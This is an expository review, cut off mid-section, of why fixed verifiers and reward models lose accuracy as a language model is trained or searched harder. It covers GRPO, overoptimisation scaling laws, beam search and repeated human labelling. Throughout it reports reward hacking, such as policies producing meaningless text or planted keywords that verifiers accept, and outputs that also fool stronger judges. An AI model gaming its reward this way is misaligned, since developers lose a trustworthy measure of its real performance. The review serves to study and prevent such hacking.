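# Training a verifier alongside a changing language model

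## Why a fixed verifier loses accuracy as the model changes

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a language model's output is correct or good. Developers use verifiers to supply the reward during training and to choose among several answers once the model is in use. A learned verifier depends on the outputs in its training data, and a hand-written one depends on the answer formats its programmers foresaw. Further training changes how the language model writes and which mistakes it makes, so a fixed verifier that judged the early outputs well may judge later ones badly. Researchers have responded by relabelling or reweighting the verifier's data, training the verifier alongside the model, and adding checks as old ones fail.

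### Generators, verifiers and the training loop

The generator is the model that produces the outputs. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a map from a problem to a probability distribution over responses. A verifier takes the problem and one response and returns a verdict, in the simplest case 1 to accept and 0 to reject. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the generator the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. A reward model is a verifier that returns a numerical score, which training uses as the reward.

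In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers into programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, programs that execute the output (for example, by running code against tests), and language models that act as judges. An outcome label records only whether the final answer is correct, while a process-level verifier judges the individual steps of a solution. A false positive is a bad output that the verifier accepts, such as a correct answer reached through a flawed derivation when the developer wants valid reasoning. A false negative is a good output that the verifier rejects.

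Most recent training on mathematics and code uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem the policy samples a group of outputs, and the verifier gives each output i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, then samples again from the updated policy. Outputs sampled from the current policy are called on-policy data. Suppose the verifier accepts two outputs in a group of eight, with a reward of 1 for each accepted output and 0 for each rejected one. The mean reward is 0.25, each accepted output has an advantage of +1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier accepts all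 eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

When there is no answer key, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses from the starting model, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores higher. The objective usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current language model and the starting one, which measures how far the current model's probability distribution has moved from the original. In either set-up, a frozen verifier is one whose parameters stay the same throughout training.

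### Three causes of drift

Drift is a change in the distribution of outputs that a verifier must judge. It can come from training updates, a new base model, or a change in decoding, and each cause requires different evidence.

Each training update changes the policy slightly. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against several verifiers, including a small language model they had fine-tuned for the job. On a fixed test set of hard cases, fine-tuning had raised this verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62. At each checkpoint during training, they sampled responses to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o grade them for comparison. After about 450 iterations, the verifier's reward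 rose sharply above GPT-4o's, which later fell steeply, because the policy had learned to produce certain meaningless text that the verifier accepted. This is reward hacking, which means raising the verifier's score without doing the intended task better. The same small model without fine-tuning had scored worse on the fixed test set but showed no such divergence during training.

A new base model changes the outputs all at once, which can make a fixed verifier less accurate even if nobody has optimised against it. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. As the generator became stronger, verifiers rejected a markedly smaller share of its wrong answers, because strong models make mistakes that are harder to detect. Their acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers a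 verifier rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator improved. Hand-written programs can also become less accurate, but by missing more correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that a widely used rule-based checker recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers the rules handle badly.

The third cause is a change in the decoding distribution, which can happen even when the generator's parameters stay fixed. This is the distribution of outputs a model produces under its sampling settings and any search or selection applied on top. Raising the temperature makes the model pick less probable tokens more often, so the verifier has more unusual outputs to judge. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Although each draw still comes from the old distribution, the selected outputs follow a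 different one, and a larger n makes it more likely that a rare output the verifier overrates will be drawn and selected.

### The formal problem

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the difficulty precisely for preference reward models, and the argument carries over to other learned verifiers. Write π₁ for the policy whose outputs supplied the verifier's training data and πₜ for the policy at a later step t. Let Lₜ(θ) be the expected error of a verifier with parameters θ on outputs of πₜ. Developers fit θ₁, the setting that minimises L₁. The setting they need at step t is θₜ, which minimises Lₜ. By definition,

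Lₜ(θ₁) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

and in general the two sides are equal only while πₜ is still π₁.

The inequality is trivially true, since no parameter setting can have lower error than the best one. It matters when the verifier is misspecified, meaning that no available setting reproduces the true judgement everywhere. If one did, it would minimise the error under both policies, and it could in principle be found with enough data from π₁, because a language model gives every possible output a nonzero probability. A misspecified verifier fits common outputs at the expense of rare ones, and which outputs are common depends on the policy.

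Fitting a straight line to a curve illustrates why a fixed verifier loses accuracy as the model changes. For the curve y = x², the best line for x spread evenly between 0 and 1 is y = x − 1/6, which is never off by more than about 0.17 in that range. At x = 3, the line gives 2.83, but the true value is 9. Adding more evenly spread points between 0 and 1 would not change the line. The best line for x between 2 and 3 has a slope of 5, but it is far off near zero.

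Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change in frequency while the correct label for each input stays the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contrasts it with concept shift, in which the label for a given input changes. Training the model changes which proofs the verifier receives, but not whether a given proof is correct.

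Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may fail to reach the best policy, even with unlimited preference data and training, because the policy's updates rely on θ₁. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which the policy picks points on a plane and a network with four hidden units learns the reward. The network ranked pairs of points well under the starting policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. The KL penalty slows this by keeping the policy near the region where the verifier is accurate, but it doesn't correct the verifier outside that region. One remedy is importance weighting, which refits the verifier to its old data and gives more weight to outputs the new policy is more likely to produce.

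### Why optimisation makes the shift worse

Training against a fixed verifier pushes the policy toward outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, because they earn the same reward as correct ones. Covariate shift from random changes to the policy would be as likely to make these outputs rarer as more common. Gupta and Joshi write that "GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". The effect is stronger on hard problems. If all eight outputs in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that output has an advantage of +2.65 and the rest have −0.38, so training on the group only reinforces the mistake.

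How a fixed verifier's errors affect training depends on the kind of error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what the output looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the output. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors. To compare the two kinds, they trained language models on sums of decimal numbers, where an exact verifier is available, and added errors of each kind to a copy of that verifier. Moderate random noise delayed learning but left final performance about the same. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every output then earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled below the level reached by training with the exact verifier.

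When the verifier was made to accept any answer containing a planted keyword, the results depended on the keyword. With "Certainly", the models put the word before mostly correct arithmetic and improved only part of the way. With "python", they began writing code with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low, and in one comparison an error pattern with a lower rate led to collapse while one with a higher rate led only to a plateau. This is a strong reason not to certify a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed test set, though the errors were artificial and the task was narrow.

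### An illustrative example

In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of those. Some of the 700 wrong outputs share a style that makes the verifier more likely to accept them, such as a confident layout. It accepts 90% of these and 5% of the other wrong outputs.

| | Style in 2% of wrong outputs | Style in 60% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 285 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
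| Wrong outputs in the style accepted | about 13 of 14 | 378 of 420 |
| Other wrong outputs accepted | about 34 of 686 | 14 of 280 |
| Acceptance rate | 33% | 68% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 86% | 42% |

The verifier and the policy's true success rate of 30% are the same in both columns, but the false-positive rate rises from 7% to 56% and the average reward doubles. A developer who watched only the reward curve would report good progress.

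Training could bring this about quickly. Suppose each round multiplies the probability of every kind of output by the rate at which the verifier accepts it, and then rescales. The style's share of wrong outputs rises from 2% to 27% after one round and to 87% after two. The rule multiplies correct outputs by a slightly larger factor than styled ones, so the style may do limited damage where the policy can already find correct answers. The danger is greatest on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

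Decoding can expose the same weakness without any training. In the left-hand column, 14 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and in the style. If the verifier gives those outputs its highest scores, a single sample is one of them 1.4% of the time, but best-of-100 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of 100 samples, returns one about 76% of the time. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to how true quality first rises and then falls as this kind of selection gets stronger.

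A fixed verifier does not always fail, however, because its errors do little harm if the policy never learns to exploit them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a fixed reward over 100 steps of training, checking all 25,600 of the policy's answers in each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy. This is limited evidence, since the fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues also looked sound at step 100. Stronger evidence comes from their longer run with a verifier that gave a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Gupta and Joshi also describe programming tests that let some wrong programs through, but the share of such programs did not grow over 800 steps.

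### The dilemma of joint training

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) explains that a reward model is likely to misgeneralise if it learns only from offline data collected before training. It misjudges outputs unlike those in its data, and the policy will move towards such outputs as it trains. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already shown this in Atari video games. When a new agent was trained from scratch against a frozen, fully trained reward model, its score according to the reward model went up while its actual game score plummeted.

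If developers instead co-train the two models, gathering new feedback on the policy's own outputs and updating both together, the policy determines what data the verifier learns from. Casper and colleagues describe the result as auto-induced distributional shift, Krueger and colleagues' term for any case in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. Their standard example is a recommendation system that can improve its predictions either by learning more about its users or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Such shift is not inherently harmful. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data because drivers brake in response.

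In joint training, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear. Fresh labels can correct overrating fairly easily if labellers can recognise the fault, because the policy produces many examples of it. Underrating is harder to correct. If the reward model gives low scores to an unusual but valid method of proof, the policy stops using it, so labellers no longer see it and the error remains. Casper and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate in this way once the policy no longer generates varied alternatives, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety anyway.

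Deciding when to collect new labels is also difficult. Collecting them too often wastes much of the information in the old ones, but waiting too long lets the policy reach regions where the reward model is unreliable. Casper and colleagues class these problems as tractable rather than fundamental. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) expresses more concern about cases where no source outside the evaluator and policy provides ground truth, since the two may then come to rely on the same shortcuts and agree on wrong answers.

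### What to ask of each method

A method can update the verifier's parameters, the weights on its old data, or a set of checks around it. Updating after every policy step would track the policy most closely, but Ackermann and colleagues judge this computationally infeasible for a reward model that must be refitted each time, so they retrain in a few stages instead.

Gupta and Joshi point out that almost every published error rate for a verifier comes from a fixed set of outputs. They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training.

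The source of the labels for those outputs matters at least as much. Answer keys, tests and human judgements can serve as an external anchor, a source of labels that neither the generator nor the verifier can change. The policy's own majority vote is not an external anchor, because it changes with the policy. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the accuracy of rewards based on such a vote fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

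*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises researchers to test whether a policy improves under measures other than the reward model that trained it. The clearest example is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where researchers trained a policy against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output, so they could measure the gap between the two scores at each step. Few real tasks have an exact verifier, so researchers usually substitute a stronger model, such as the GPT-4o grader of Huang and colleagues, whose verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. But the stronger model can fail along with the verifier it is supposed to check. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against one set of judges and produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge.

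## Applying a verifier to heavier search or to another model

A verifier can become less accurate even if the generator's weights stay fixed, when developers draw more samples for it to choose from or let it steer the generation. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in an early study of learned verifiers, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 grade-school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each at a temperature of 0.7, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a separate verifier for one pass over these roughly 750,000 solutions. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the verifier picked one. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

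The generator was trained for only two epochs (passes over the problems), although its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving with further training. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, because the model became overconfident and its solutions became more alike. A verifier trained on these similar solutions would have had fewer kinds of mistakes to learn from.

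Accuracy improved as the number of candidates rose to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The generator had not changed, so selection alone caused the decline. Letting several top-ranked candidates vote on the final answer helped, because one overrated solution could no longer decide the answer alone. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

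### Scaling laws for selection and training

Measuring this rise and fall with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true reward and used it to label pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

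Their measure of optimisation is d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. In best-of-n sampling this depends only on n. If F is the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output, selection multiplies that output's probability by nFⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and the gain in true reward closely followed

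R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by extending the experiment to n = 60,000.

True reward peaks at d = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to n of about 1,400.

| Samples (n) | KL | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
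| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first 100 samples give 94% of the maximum gain here, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is loses little by stopping early. The decline after the peak is also slow, because KL grows only logarithmically with n.

For reinforcement learning the best fit was

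R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

with different values of α and β. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method reveals little about the other. At equal proxy scores the two looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true reward.

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL, though Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It left the policy at a lower KL but did not raise the true reward at any given KL, though this result may depend on the training settings.

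Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the downturn. If a proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, so the average true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs outside the proxy's training distribution, where its relation to true reward weakens. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy that learns this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

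The synthetic design has two weaknesses. The gold and proxy models share an architecture and may share errors, and the gold model cannot reveal cases where human labellers would choose badly.

Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall, but the exact curves remain somewhat uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's preferences, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fit about as well.

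A larger revision concerns the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As the number of training comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward that each proxy could deliver grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. Growth as ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root.

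Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth by modelling optimisation as a choice among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows only as √(ln M). A KL budget K imposes a separate ceiling proportional to √K. Raising K far above about ln M therefore cannot increase the attainable reward and risks over-optimising the proxy. A developer who wants to search harder needs more preference data first. The researchers have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training a policy.

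### Why step-by-step search shifts the distribution further

Best-of-n uses the verifier only after the generator has finished, but a process-level verifier can also guide the generator as it writes. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of beam search with two settings, N and M. The generator writes N versions of the first step, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M. The generator then writes M continuations of each, which brings the total back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. In lookahead search, the generator writes up to k further steps before the verifier scores a step, and the search uses the score at the end of that preview to decide whether to keep the original step.

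In both procedures, the verifier's earlier scores determine which partial solutions it scores next. If it scores a strange step too highly, the next candidates all continue from that step, where its scores may be even less reliable. If it rejects the only promising line of argument, later scores cannot restore it. Best-of-n is less sensitive to these errors because a solution with a step that would score poorly is still completed, and the verifier can score it as a whole.

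The KL formula shows how quickly the effect builds up. If a greedy search samples 16 candidates for each step and keeps the highest-scoring one, each choice adds ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84, to the KL divergence, for a total of 18.4 over a ten-step solution. Best-of-16 over complete solutions generates the same number of steps but adds 1.84 only once. Best-of-n would need about 250 million complete solutions to move the distribution as far as the greedy search does. Beam search moves it less than greedy search because it keeps several candidates at each step.

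Suppose 5% of the steps the generator writes are repetitive, and the verifier overrates them. An ordinary ten-step solution contains half a repetitive step on average, and the most repetitive of 16 solutions contains about two. When the greedy search chooses among 16 candidates for each step, at least one is repetitive 56% of the time. The search selects a repetitive candidate whenever there is one, so its ten-step solution contains between five and six repetitive steps on average.

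Snell and colleagues found failures of this kind when they ran PaLM 2, a Google language model, on competition mathematics. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n when both had small sampling budgets, but often did worse as the budget approached 256 solutions. Lookahead search, the strongest optimiser of the three, generally did worst with the same amount of computation. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps.

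The results depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, larger budgets made beam search worse. The verifier already judged most ordinary solutions to those questions correctly, so a stronger search mainly exploited its mistakes. On moderately hard questions, where the generator seldom found a correct solution unaided, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest questions, no method helped much.

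*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar reversal with other generators. In one comparison, repeated sampling without guidance overtook search guided by an outcome verifier at four samples and led by about 20% at 32. Guidance again helped most on moderately hard problems, but the loss from scaling up grew with difficulty, so it is unsafe to assume that heavy search does harm only on easy questions.

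### Moving a verifier to another base model

Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger generator, and suspected that verifiers may rely on coarse cues that separate a particular generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Such cues might not work for another generator. Snell and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a process-level verifier on PRM800K, a public dataset of human judgements on the individual steps of GPT-4's solutions, and applied it to PaLM 2. The verifier was easily exploited, even by best-of-n sampling. They suspected that the cause was the difference between the two models' solutions.

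To replace the human labels, they had PaLM 2 complete each partial solution several times and scored the latest step by the share of completions that ended correctly. The new verifier worked much better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the generator, because the meaning of the labels also changed. The human labels in PRM800K record whether a step is sound, whereas the new labels estimated how likely PaLM 2 was to succeed from that point.

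Labels of the second kind create a problem of their own when the verifier moves. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the verifier's error into two parts. Let r be its score for a partial solution, q₁ the probability that the generator used for labelling would finish it correctly, and q₂ the same probability for the generator now in use. Then

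r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is ordinary prediction error, which more training data can reduce. The second remains even if the verifier predicts q₁ perfectly. From a partial solution that ends in a difficult integral, a weak generator might reach the right answer 20% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time. A perfect verifier for the weak generator would score this partial solution at 0.2, which might make the strong generator abandon a good approach. Changing the generator changes the correct label, so this is concept shift rather than covariate shift.

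*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer more broadly, pairing several public process-level verifiers with generators from the Llama and Qwen families. With Llama-3.1-8B, search guided by some of the verifiers did worse than a plain majority vote among the generator's answers. Verifiers trained on data from Qwen's mathematical models performed well with both Llama and Qwen generators, and their advantage grew with the sampling budget.

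The better search method also depended on the verifier. Best-of-n usually beat step-by-step search with the weaker verifiers but usually lost to it with the stronger ones. Liu and colleagues explain that choosing every step with a mismatched verifier tends to trap the search in a poor line of reasoning. In one example, a verifier trained on relatively short solutions gave high scores to short responses and led the search to a wrong answer. The search reached the correct answer with a related verifier trained on solutions about 40% longer.

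These results complicate the explanation that Snell and colleagues gave for their failure with PRM800K. Liu and colleagues report that a verifier trained on the same dataset and built on a Qwen mathematics model generalised better than verifiers built on Mistral or Llama. The data can therefore still be useful when the generator changes, and the verifier's own mathematical ability may matter as much as how well it matches the generator. Sharing a base model with the generator does not guarantee success either, since two of the verifiers that performed poorly with Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned versions of it.

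Other researchers report successful transfers. *MASPRM* (2025) trained a verifier to score intermediate steps in systems of several cooperating language models, using outputs from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and applied it unchanged to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Tree search with this verifier was 8.7 to 13.0 percentage points more accurate than a search guided by the Llama model's own probabilities. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updated a reward model on outputs from Llama-3-8B and then used it to train a Mistral model. The Mistral model scored up to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval-2, a test of instruction following, than when trained with the original reward model.

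Neither comparison measures how much the mismatch hurt performance, because that would require a second verifier trained on outputs of the new generator. *MASPRM* includes a control of this kind, but for a change of task rather than a change of generator. On grade-school problems, search scored 62.5% without a learned verifier, 73.6% with one trained on competition mathematics, and 82.9% with one trained on grade-school problems. The mismatched verifier therefore gave just over half the gain of the matched one. A similar control for a change of generator would show whether retraining the verifier is worthwhile.

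### Training the verifier on what the search produces

One remedy is to train the verifier on outputs from the search it will guide. A developer would run the search with the current verifier, save the partial solutions it visits, and have the generator complete each one several times to estimate its chance of success. The retrained verifier would then lead the search to different partial solutions, so the developer would need to repeat the process. The estimates should also reflect how the generator will complete solutions when the verifier is in use, since a partial solution that rarely succeeds under ordinary sampling may often succeed under search.

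Snell and colleagues trained their verifier on ordinary samples from their own generator, without beam search outputs. It was harder to exploit with best-of-n than the verifier trained on PRM800K, but beam search still found repetitive and overly short solutions that it overrated. This is consistent with a mismatch between the training samples and the search outputs, though they did not test this by training a second verifier on search outputs.

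Gao and colleagues offer a rough estimate of what repeated updating could achieve in reinforcement learning. If developers refit the reward model at k equally spaced stages, each covering a distance d/k, the formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra reward is βd ln k, so moving from one stage to two adds as much reward as moving from two to four. Updating helps most when the policy moves far from its starting point. The calculation rests on two untested assumptions, that α and β stay the same at each stage and that the distances simply add. Updating would not reduce the loss from random error, because fresh data from the new policy would also contain noise.

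### Training the generator around a frozen verifier

The opposite approach keeps the verifier fixed and teaches the generator to use its feedback. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studies a loop in which a generator writes a solution and a verifier accepts it or rejects it with written comments. After each rejection the generator revises its solution, for up to 20 rounds. Like other forms of heavy search, this loop can exceed the verifier's ability to judge solutions. With an untrained verifier, the scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated.

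Wu and Raghunathan first train a better verifier. Training with an answer key can teach a model to tell whether a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is. The same model can often find the mistake when it also has a reference solution, because it then only needs to compare the two. Wu and Raghunathan therefore use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the problem, the attempted solution and the reference, while the student receives only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and comments, and training moves its probabilities on that text towards the teacher's. A second reward, based on the answer key, encourages correct verdicts. Once trained, the verifier works without references.

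Wu and Raghunathan tested the method on difficult mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, an open model of 8 billion parameters, as the generator. On "Hard" problems, which this model solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, the loop reached 27.4% accuracy with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On "Hardest" problems, which the model had not solved in any of 32 attempts, the loop reached 5.5% with the trained verifier. A verifier half the generator's size did nearly as well on the Hard set after the same training, at 26.4%. Training with rewards for verdicts alone helped only slightly, as did adding a second model to grade the comments. The second grader was an idea from DeepSeekMath-V2's work on proofs, but Wu and Raghunathan had to substitute GPT-5.2 for the original grader.

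The second step trained the generator inside the loop, starting from a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. The verifier was trained from that same version and then frozen. In each episode, the generator wrote a solution, received the verifier's comments and revised. The answer key determined the reward for the final revision, so a wrong solution received no reward even if the verifier accepted it. The generator's outputs could still drift away from the verifier's training data, but training no longer pushed them towards wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

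First-attempt accuracy rose even without a verifier at test time, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain. With the verifier, accuracy on the Hardest problems reached 27.3% by the final round, compared with 16.1% for the generator given only the longer ordinary training.

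The trained verifier accounts for only part of the improvement in first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan repeated the procedure without reference solutions, having the generator comment on its own work.

| Accuracy on both problem sets together | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Loop training with self-verification | 29.8% | 39.4% |
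| Loop training with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Self-verification accounted for 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of that improvement seems to come from practice at revision. The trained verifier made a larger difference after repeated revision, adding 3.9 points.

The generator also has to suit the decoding procedure. Wu and Raghunathan compared revision with best-of-n at equal computation. Revision worked better with the original Qwen3-8B and with the generator trained in the loop, but best-of-n worked better with the generator that had received only ordinary reinforcement learning. That generator had learned to do well on its first attempt and had not been trained to use comments. The trained verifier beat the untrained one under both procedures with all three generators, which is good evidence that its advantage carries over between forms of search.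 But Wu and Raghunathan ran only one round of loop training, so it is unclear how much further the generator could improve before the frozen verifier's comments stopped being useful.

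## Relabelling or reweighting data for preference reward models

The most direct way to keep a reward model accurate is to have people compare outputs from the current policy and retrain the reward model on their judgments. This gives the reward model new human evidence, but it takes time and money in every round. Researchers have therefore tried to get some of the same benefit from existing comparisons, either by reweighting them or by adding new unlabelled outputs.

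### New human comparisons for each new model

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives early evidence for collecting fresh labels during training. The researchers trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots while people compared short clips of the agents' behaviour. Agents did worse when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which made rallies extremely long.

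In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues found that continuous labelling improved GPT-2's summaries but made little difference when the model continued stories in a given style. Continuous labelling was also difficult to run, so they suggested collecting labels in batches as a compromise. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), updating the reward model and the policy about once a week. In a test with equal numbers of comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on a mixture that included outputs from newer models.

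Meta used the same approach on a larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, which it released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a weekly cycle that produced more than a million comparisons in 14 batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose the better one. The developers trained new reward models on the accumulated comparisons, used them to train the next chat model, and sampled responses from that model for later batches.

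*Llama 2* describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both started from a checkpoint of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they scored. The developers trained most versions of the chat model by rejection sampling, which is best-of-n sampling with a training step added. For each prompt, the model generated several responses, and the developers fine-tuned it on the one that the reward model scored highest. Each version therefore moved towards outputs that the previous reward model scored highly.

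Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it is not trained on outputs from the new chat model, so they gathered comparisons with the latest version before each new round of tuning. They also kept older data, training the helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of data from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The public data had helped to start the process, and they kept it because it did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

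The chat model also needed older data. Its third version was fine-tuned only on samples from the second and became worse at writing rhyming lines, so the developers added the best samples from earlier versions back into the training data.

Llama 2-Chat improved over these rounds, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fresh comparisons, because the amount of data, the prompts and eventually the training algorithm also changed. The smaller test by Bai and colleagues is better evidence on that point.

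Fresh labels also became harder to produce as the model improved. Annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses, and they moved from simple prompts to more complex ones. The policy also influences what the reward model learns next, an effect Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. Retraining the reward model does not always stop reward hacking, and it failed to do so in one case involving Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models.

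Later developers kept the repeated rounds but relied more on automatic labels. Ackermann and colleagues cite two examples from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and a published recipe called RLHF Workflow. In both, developers repeatedly sample from the latest model, score the samples with a reward model, and train on the results. This gives the policy up-to-date training data but does not by itself update the reward model.

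### Reweighting old comparisons

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, which Ackermann and colleagues published in July 2025, retrains the reward model without new samples or new labels. It starts from the standard way of fitting a reward model to comparisons. Suppose that a person who reads two responses to a prompt s prefers w to l. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of this choice depends on the difference between the two rewards:

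P(w preferred to l) = σ(R(s, w) − R(s, l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

ℓ = −log σ(R(s, w) − R(s, l))

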